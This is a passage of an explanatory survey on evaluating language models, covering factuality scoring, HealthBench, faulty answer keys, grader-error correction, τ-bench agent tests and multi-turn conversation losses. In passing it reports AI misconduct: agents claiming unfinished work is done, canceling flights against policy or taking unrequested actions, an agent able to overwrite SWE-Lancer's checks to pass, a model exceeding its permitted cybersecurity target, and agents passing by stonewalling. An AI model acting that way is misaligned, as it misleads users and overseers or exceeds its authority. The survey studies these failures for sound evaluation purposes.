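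VeriScore, a 2024 successor to SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims and sets *K* at the median number of claims in a set of answers, so adding a wordy model to a comparison can change the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that such changes moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops *K* and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. This avoids an arbitrary setting but leaves readers to decide how to weigh the two.

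VeriScore also gives credit for true claims that don't answer the question. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, about two fifths of the long answers contained such claims. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. These drops are probably upper limits, because human annotators thought 45% of the claims removed as irrelevant were relevant.

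The choice of evidence affects measured precision even more than filler does. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds no support for it, just as a citation can fail to support a true statement. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the training methods changed.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall more directly. It retrieves documents about the question, extracts relevant facts from them and measures how many of these an answer covers. Irrelevant claims therefore don't increase recall. But a fact that the documents omit can't count toward recall either.

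### Medical advice

Advice can be bad even if every claim in it is true, for example if it leaves out the one warning the person needs. HealthBench, the source of the questions in the audit of Google's health answers, addresses this by grading answers against criteria written by doctors. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original test, checks which criteria an answer meets.

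*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how HealthBench scores answers. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful or false advice. An answer's score is its total points divided by the sum of all the positive values, and a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the criteria are these:

- tells the parent to have the baby seen the same day (+10)
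- asks how old the baby is (+6)
- explains how to take the temperature (+4)
- recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children (−8).

An answer that meets all four criteria gets 12 of 20 points, or 60%. One that only tells the parent to have the baby seen gets 50%. Good advice can therefore offset dangerous advice in the score, so an evaluator should report failures on the most serious criteria separately. ClinConsensus partly avoids this problem by requiring answers to meet a coverage threshold.

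OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its decisions with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 out of 1. Macro F1 weights "met" and "not met" decisions equally, so a grader can't score well by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with agreement between 55% and 75% in both cases.

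Agreement between physicians is a modest standard. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed, most of which had two graders. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The check covered only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

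Physicians disagreed least about criteria on hedging (19.2%) and most about those on asking for context (30.0%). They may therefore find it relatively easy to agree on whether an answer should be cautious, which can't be determined by counting hedges. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Adding the missing details might make grading somewhat more consistent, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

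### Adjusting HealthBench for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and now adjusts the scores:

adjusted score = score − *c* × (length − 2,000).

Length is the number of characters in the final answer, excluding the reasoning. Answers of fewer than 2,000 characters gain points. The adjustment rate, *c*, is equivalent to 2.99 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters on HealthBench and 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work.

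These are OpenAI's results on HealthBench from September 2026.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

The adjustment moves GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, from third place to first on the original HealthBench. Its result on HealthBench Professional is more convincing because it ranks first there with or without the adjustment, and especially because OpenAI thinks leading models are approaching the limit of what the original HealthBench can distinguish.

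The adjustment can be much larger for wordier models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) presents a medical model whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters on HealthBench Hard, a harder version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700. These lengths imply that before the adjustment KMed-31B scored about 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39. After it, KMed-31B scored 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.

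Like other corrections for length, this formula applies the same penalty to useful content as to padding, which earns no points. Useful content can still raise the score. If a 300-character warning earns 5 of 50 available points, it adds 10 points to the score out of 100, while the length penalty on HealthBench Professional subtracts less than 1 point.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated how length affected its scores by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. It used the results to adjust the scores of ten models. On standardized cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. The adjustment may also remove credit for useful additions, because the longer answers differed in content as well as length.

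Developers have already begun shortening answers to reduce the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose answers averaged 4,383 characters. After its developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000, the average fell to 2,789, which reduces the penalty on HealthBench Professional by 4.7 points. Their data suggest that shortening answers further could make them worse. Before any penalty, answers under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The short answers may have been to different kinds of question, but some probably left out things that the doctors wanted.

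### Wrong answer keys and faulty questions

When a strong model's answer is marked wrong, the fault may be in the question, the reference answer or the grading. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine questions from six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the remaining 12 the model was wrong.

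After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the researchers removed 86 of the 202 questions, all from those the model had failed. If it had scored zero on all 86, removing them would alone have raised its score to 82%. The researchers also didn't review the questions the model had apparently got right, where a wrong reference answer might have matched the model's wrong answer.

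The results on two other benchmarks are stronger evidence. Experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and liquids. They repaired 29 and removed only one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. They also worked out their own solutions to 56 of the 70 questions in CritPt, a set of research-level problems. The model scored 82.6% on those 56 with their original wording, compared with a published 32.3% on all 70. These models are clearly much better at such problems than the original scores suggested.

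A common fault was that questions didn't state which convention to use. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without defining the units of spin. Two standard definitions give answers that differ by a factor of four, so a model could solve the problem correctly and still be marked wrong.

Haas and colleagues found similar faults in simpler questions. The original SimpleQA listed 8,282 as the number of UN volunteers serving in 2019, and its grader rejected 8,333. SimpleQA Verified accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

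*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer benchmarks contain errors carried over from the older ones they were built from, such as the school mathematics set GSM8K. It also found that RM-Bench, a test for reward models, sometimes pairs a very brief answer with a detailed one that contains a deliberate flaw, and labels the brief one as better. In some of these pairs, the brief answer leaves out so much that the flawed one is more useful, so a reward model that picks the more useful answer is marked wrong.

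### Estimating and correcting a grader's errors

The method that corrected the support rate for Google's health answers works for any grader if people check a sample of its decisions. They need to find out what share of right answers the grader accepts, *s*, and what share of wrong answers it accepts, *f*. Then

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It will give a model that is right half the time a score of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time a score of 84%. A real difference of 40 points shrinks to 24. Putting 60% into the formula gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, as it should.

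The correction adds uncertainty because *s* and *f* are estimates. If the grader marks 1,000 answers, and people have checked 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the 95% range for the true accuracy is about 40% to 60%. Having the grader mark a million answers would narrow the range only to about 41% to 59%. To narrow it much further, people have to check more answers.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a lenient grader can look accurate when most answers are right. If 95% of the answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Because it accepts every right answer and every wrong one, *s* and *f* are both 1, so the correction formula divides by zero and no correction can recover the true accuracy. An evaluator should therefore include plenty of wrong answers in the sample.

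Other checks start from the grader's verdicts and need a different calculation. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Among the claims on which the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, so 35% of the rejected claims were supported. If the same rates applied to the untrained model's biographies, where VeriScore accepted 35.1% of claims, the share of claims actually supported would be 0.97 × 35.1% + 0.35 × 64.9%, or about 57%. This estimate is rough because the 300 claims came from several models and were not all from biographies.

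*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that *s* and *f* can be measured once and used for every model only if the grader makes the same kinds of error at the same rates on each model's answers. Differences in style can easily change those rates. Suppose the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers from a terse model but 50% from a wordy one, and 90% of right answers from both. If the wordy model is right half the time, its reported score will be 70%. Correcting this with the terse model's figures gives 67%, which is still 17 points too high. When two models write very differently, people should check a sample of answers from each.

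## Measuring tool use and completed tasks

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant for a refund on a $40 kettle. The assistant replies, "I've refunded $40 to your card, and it should arrive within five days. Sorry again for the trouble!" The reply is polite and complete, but the shop's database shows no refund. An evaluator who scores only the message will give it a high mark, so evaluators need to check the database.

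An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that it runs by writing calls such as refund(order=1234, amount=40). An agent's report of success is poor evidence that it used its tools correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, in which a program checked the saved files item by item. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points (87%), the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation. Many of the errors came from misreading the screen, so the agents may not have detected them.

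### From single calls to side effects

The simplest check is whether the agent chose the right tool and filled in the right arguments, such as the order number and the amount. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* does this by turning each call into a tree, with the function name at the top and its arguments below. Two calls that list the same arguments in a different order then count as equal. The method works for thousands of functions. The leaderboard also tests whether a model avoids making a call when none is needed. Leading models did well on single calls but had more trouble with memory and long tasks.

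A tool call can pass a format check and still be wrong. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, which reports results from simulated airline customer service, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. A customer wanted to remove a passenger called Sophia from a booking. The model's first call contained an invented reservation number and a passenger named John Doe, born on January 1, 1990. The tool's format rules allowed these values. Comparing the call with a correct one would have exposed the error, but in a long task the correct call depends on what the agent has already done.

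An evaluator can also check the sequence of steps. If the shop requires proof of identity before a refund, the identity check should come before the refund in the log. Requiring an exact match with one reference sequence would be a mistake, because it rarely matters whether the agent looks up the order or the customer's address first.

The final state of the system is often the best thing to check. In the kettle example, the database should contain one refund of $40 to the right card. With this check, the agent can choose its own steps, and the tone of its message can't affect the result.

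Evaluators who check only whether an AI agent issued a refund would not notice if it also canceled the customer's other order, so they also need to check that nothing else changed. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, tests for unintended changes as well as completed tasks. Such tests can still miss a broken rule. For example, if an agent must check a customer's identity before issuing a refund, doing the two in the wrong order leaves the same record.

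### One τ-bench task from request to score

The best-known test of final states is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which is built around customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. A successful run looks like this:

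1. The agent finds her account from her name and zip code, then looks up her order and the available products.
2. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent explains that she has to choose.
3. The agent tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. She chooses the return and confirms it. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card, and the order's status changes to "return requested".
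5. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the target state, which is the original database plus this one return. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64".

The score is

score = database matches × required information present,

where each part is 0 or 1. These are the scores for some possible runs:

| What the agent does | Database | Information | Score |
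|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the return and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States both amounts and confirms a return it never made | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the return but states only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States both amounts and makes the return without asking her to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last run breaks the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation, but still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

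Comparing the database with a single target also requires each task to have only one correct outcome. The researchers looked for ambiguous instructions by running each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining the tasks with few or no successes.

Searching for exact text is cruder. In an airline task described by OpenRouter, the program looks for "23553", so an agent that gives the customer's savings as "$23,552.50" fails. But the same check caught a real mistake by GPT-4o-mini, which changed five bookings correctly and then told the customer that the savings were $14,965.

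To find out how much the tasks depended on the policy, Yao and colleagues removed it from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. A high score on the shop tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows a company's rules, since common sense is enough for most of those tasks.

### Harder versions of τ-bench

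In the original τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added phone support tasks in which the customer has tools too, so the agent may have to talk the customer through a step. Models did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. These tasks are now too easy to separate the best models. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3%.

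In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, added a banking test in which agents have to find the rules themselves. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes a collection of 698 documents. The average task requires information from 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. GPT-5.2 had the best result at launch, succeeding on 25.5% of the tasks. Giving agents the relevant documents raised the best result only to about 40%, so finding the information wasn't the only difficulty. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* explains that the score depends on updates to the bank's database, regardless of how polished the conversation sounds.

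In the banking tasks, some mistakes in the process show up in the final state. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit, and handling the two requests in the wrong order leaves incorrect records. Sierra also found that many models took the right actions but then spoiled the result with unrequested ones, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card.

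### The chance that every attempt succeeds

The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In one of OpenRouter's airline tasks, a customer wants to cancel a ticket that can't be canceled under the policy. GPT-4o-mini refused in one run, but in another it canceled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

Yao and colleagues measure this inconsistency with pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

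pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Evaluators then average the estimates over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, so its estimated success rate is 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%. That shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

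The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same eight attempts, the two measures move in opposite directions.

| Attempts (*k*) | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 100% |

Pass@k is a suitable measure for a programmer who can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. It is the wrong measure for customer service, because an action such as cancelling a customer's flight takes effect on the first attempt.

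pass^k also shows whether failures are random or concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both fail on a quarter of requests, but pass^4 is about 32% for the first agent and 75% for the second. The second agent is easier to use safely, because the company can find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to a person.

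Real agents fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have succeeded almost every time on many of the tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, between 29% and 54% of the points that four of the models lost in the office test were on items they got wrong in every attempt, so trying again would not have recovered those points.

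### When an agent can pass by doing nothing

Automatic checks also make errors. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 tests of agents, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten of the tests. In seven, an agent could pass tasks without the ability being tested or fail them despite having it. Seven of the ten had checks that could misjudge the result, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported scores.

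τ-bench had a particularly simple flaw. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. An agent that gave only empty replies would pass all of these tasks. Its 38% on the airline tasks would beat GPT-4o's 35.2%. An agent that recited the whole database would pass a few more, because some tasks required only that a certain piece of text appear in its messages.

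Other tests had faults that could make scores too high or too low. SWE-Lancer, a test of software work, kept its checks in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. By replacing the checks with one that always passes, it could score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to websites since its release broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and made one agent's score on that section 28 percentage points too low.

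The examples given to an agent can also invalidate its test results. Princeton HAL removed one agent setup from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the setup's worked examples included tasks from the test.

Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every final state that a correct solution could produce, checking the parts of the system that should stay the same, and choosing targets that an agent can't reach with a trivial change. Forbidden requests are hard to fit into this scheme because doing nothing is part of the right answer. OpenRouter noted in November 2026 that an agent could still pass tests of these requests by stonewalling the customer.

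An evaluator can at least run an agent that does nothing and publish its score beside the others. A stronger fix is to pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses would score zero on these pairs.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers, who run open-source projects, may reject code that passes its tests, so the nonprofit METR measured how often they would accept changes written by AI. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person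 or a model had written them.

Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34%, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on just under 60% of the problems, and that maintainers would have accepted a little over 20% without the adjustment, or about a third with it.

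The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the 68% comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human-written changes, which would make the gap look too large. But noise in the reviews is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Faulty tasks probably don't explain it either. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also be too strict, because programmers often write them for one particular solution. METR checked for this by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found a valid change for only one of these problems.

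Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Better instructions might fix many of these faults, and a human programmer would normally get feedback and a chance to revise. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

Newer models may also do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) mentions that for one coding test the model had instructions to follow each project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". METR's result is best read as a warning about the tests, because a 60% pass rate doesn't mean a project would accept 60% of the changes.

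### When to score the process

Checking the final state is usually enough when an agent can reach the same result in many acceptable ways and its mistakes are easy to undo. The process needs its own score when the rules concern how the agent works. A program can confirm from the log that an identity check came before a refund. Checking whether the customer really agreed to the refund is harder to automate, and a person or a judge model may have to read the conversation.

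Some harmful actions also don't change the state that the evaluator compares. An agent might read a private file it didn't need. It might also email a customer's address to the wrong person, which reverting the database wouldn't undo.

A success rate also can't show what an agent does when it has no permitted way to succeed. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

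Evaluators can score an agent's process without rewarding similarity to a reference solution or a larger number of steps. On the banking tasks, Sierra found that GPT-5.5 succeeded about 12 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2 while making fewer searches per task (9.1 versus 19.4), so an evaluator who treated more searches as a sign of care would have preferred the worse agent.

Evaluations should separately score whether the agent's final message describes the result accurately. If an agent fails to make a refund and says so, the customer can ask someone else, but if it says the refund went through, the customer may not notice the failure until the money doesn't arrive.

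### Scores in late 2026

Published scores range from nearly perfect to under 50%. Two of the tests below, MCP-Atlas and Toolathlon, measure tool use across many programs. In Scale AI's MCP-Atlas, the agent has to find the right tools in a long list, call them correctly, recover from errors and combine the results into an accurate answer. Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications. Agentpedia lists scores for both tests. The banking figure comes from Pinecone, which sells software for agents and was promoting its own product.

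| Test | High score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ² phone support | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats |
| Office tasks in a browser | 98% | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Artificial Analysis, December |
| MCP-Atlas | 83.3% | Claude Fable 5 | Agentpedia, June |
| τ² airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter, November |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September |
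| Toolathlon | 61.7% | Claude Fable 5 | Agentpedia, June |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September |
| τ banking | 46.4% | GPT-5.5 | Pinecone |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because the office test and OSWorld 2.0 give partial credit, while an airline task earns nothing unless everything is right. Several figures are also for models that their developers have since replaced.

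Small differences within a test can be meaningless too. On the airline tasks, the top 49 entries in OpenRouter's ranking scored between 74% and 80%, and many varied by two or three points between runs. GPT-5.1's first place is therefore weak evidence that it is the best of them. Changing the model that plays the customer also shifts the scores, so results from different evaluators rarely match.

### What cost and time add

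When success rates are this close, cost and time may be better reasons to choose an agent. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 72.2% of the tasks for $46, while GPT-4.5 succeeded on 70.4% for $1,135. For the banking tasks, Sierra reported that some models took nine times as long as others with similar accuracy.

Both figures depend on the tools as well as the model. In the office test, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 per attempt when it worked through the browser and $0.94 when it could edit the files with code. The top models also scored 2 to 3 points higher with code. Someone who only wants the spreadsheet finished should test agents with the tools the agents would have in actual use.

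To weigh cost against success, an evaluator can add the cost of putting failures right:

cost per request = price of an attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure.

In OpenRouter's airline results, GPT-5.1 costs $0.39 per task and fails 20.0% of the time. GLM 5.3 Flash costs $0.009 and fails 24.2% of the time. If each failure costs $5 of an employee's time, the average total per task is $1.39 for GPT-5.1 and $1.22 for GLM 5.3 Flash. If each failure costs $20, the totals are $4.39 and $4.85. GPT-5.1 is cheaper only when a failure costs more than about $9.

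This calculation assumes that both agents' failures are equally expensive. An evaluator should check this by reading some of the failures. An unnecessary refusal may take a few minutes of an employee's time, while a wrongly canceled flight could cost far more than $9.

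## Measuring whole conversations and what users achieve

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "How much paint do I need for my living room?" A benchmark version of this question would include the wall area, the number of coats and how far a liter goes, and would have one correct answer. The user has left these details out, so the assistant has to notice what is missing and ask for it. If it guesses and the user later mentions a second coat, it has to correct the guess. The user also has to understand the reply well enough to buy the right amount. Other outcomes take longer to appear, such as whether a student who got homework help can solve similar problems in an exam.

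Single-turn evaluation, which scores one answer to one complete prompt, measures none of this. Some benchmarks therefore use conversations with several messages and replies. Gupta and Siegel's *MultiChallenge Update* describes one from Scale AI that tests whether a model keeps following earlier instructions, remembers relevant details, stays consistent with its own replies and revises a text reliably. But researchers have to give models the same task both in one message and spread over several to find out how much harder a conversation makes it.

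### The same task in one message and in several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One instruction is a school problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting and wants 60. A model that gets all the facts at once can calculate that Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one message at a time.

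GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. These rules were generous, because the assistant could make several attempts and always got all the information in the end.

As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list. These are the results for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

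| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. When models got the same pieces together in one list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The loss also depends on the task. Two models that translated a document two sentences at a time did about as well as when they got the whole document at once, probably because they could translate each part separately.

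The researchers ran every conversation ten times to see whether models had become less able or less consistent. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that succeeds 60% of the time overall has an unreliability of zero if it always solves the same six of ten instructions, but 100 points if it solves each instruction in six of its ten runs.

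Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. The typical gap between a good run and a bad run on the same instruction was about 50 points. Models could often still do the task, but whether they did was partly luck. Minimizing the randomness in GPT-4o's wording cut its unreliability to 2.8 points when it got the full instruction, but only to about 30 points in the split conversations, where a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

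One likely cause is that models answer too soon. In the code and mathematics conversations, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and it may keep building on those guesses after the user has supplied the facts. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, since models might answer some kinds of instruction sooner than others.

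When the user restated all the information in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with the original instructions. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users who are not making progress to start a new conversation and put all their requirements in the first message.

### Newer models lose less, but they still lose

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

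*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for five models on 627 split instructions. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. These losses aren't percentages of the original score, so they aren't directly comparable with the 33%. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received the whole instruction at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, so a single-turn ranking is a poor guide to which model handles a conversation best.

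Models also seem to do worse on real follow-up questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested them on medical questions that patients had asked one after another. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Unlike the split instructions, these questions differed from turn to turn, and the follow-ups may simply have been harder.

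Splitting a question fairly can also be difficult, especially when each fact depends on the one before. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the model doing the splitting sometimes revealed an intermediate answer or turned a clue into a direct question. Either mistake would make the conversation easier than the original question, so the researchers tightened the rules and checked the results by hand.

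### Are long replies to blame?

Laban and Hayashi also sorted the ten conversations for each model and instruction by the average length of the assistant's replies, then compared the shortest fifth with the longest fifth. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher. On database queries, for example, conversations with the shortest replies averaged 43.8, while those with the longest averaged 31.3. Tool calls were the exception, with averages of 41.5 for the shortest replies and 50.8 for the longest.

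This comparison holds the model and the instruction fixed, so difficulty can't explain the result. But when the conversations ended might explain some of it. A conversation stopped at the first correct answer, while a failing one went on, and on several tasks the answers grew longer with each attempt. Failing conversations could therefore have longer replies on average even if length did no harm.

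The scoring may have favored brevity on two other tasks. The researchers shortened summaries of more than 300 words before scoring them, which could remove useful content. The score for table captions falls when a caption contains words that the reference captions lack.

Li and colleagues tested the length of earlier replies separately from their content. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its final answer again after the same user messages. In another version, they repeated the word to match the word count of each original reply. Across the 264 conversations in this comparison, scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacements and 6.8 points with the long ones. The content of the earlier replies seems to have affected the scores, while their length made almost no difference.

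Deleting earlier replies and putting short replacements in their place raised scores by only 2.7 points across 2,973 conversations, roughly a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls but fell by 13.3 points on code, perhaps because the model no longer had the program it was supposed to revise. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those results would have changed anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again.

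### How well a model can play the user

Most of these experiments used a language model in place of a human user, as τ-bench does for customer service. This is cheap, but simulated users may be easier to work with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2 in both cases, succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users.

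The simulated customers tended to give a lot of information at once and to stay polite when things went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for people. A person might say only that they need help with a return, leaving the agent to find out which order they mean.

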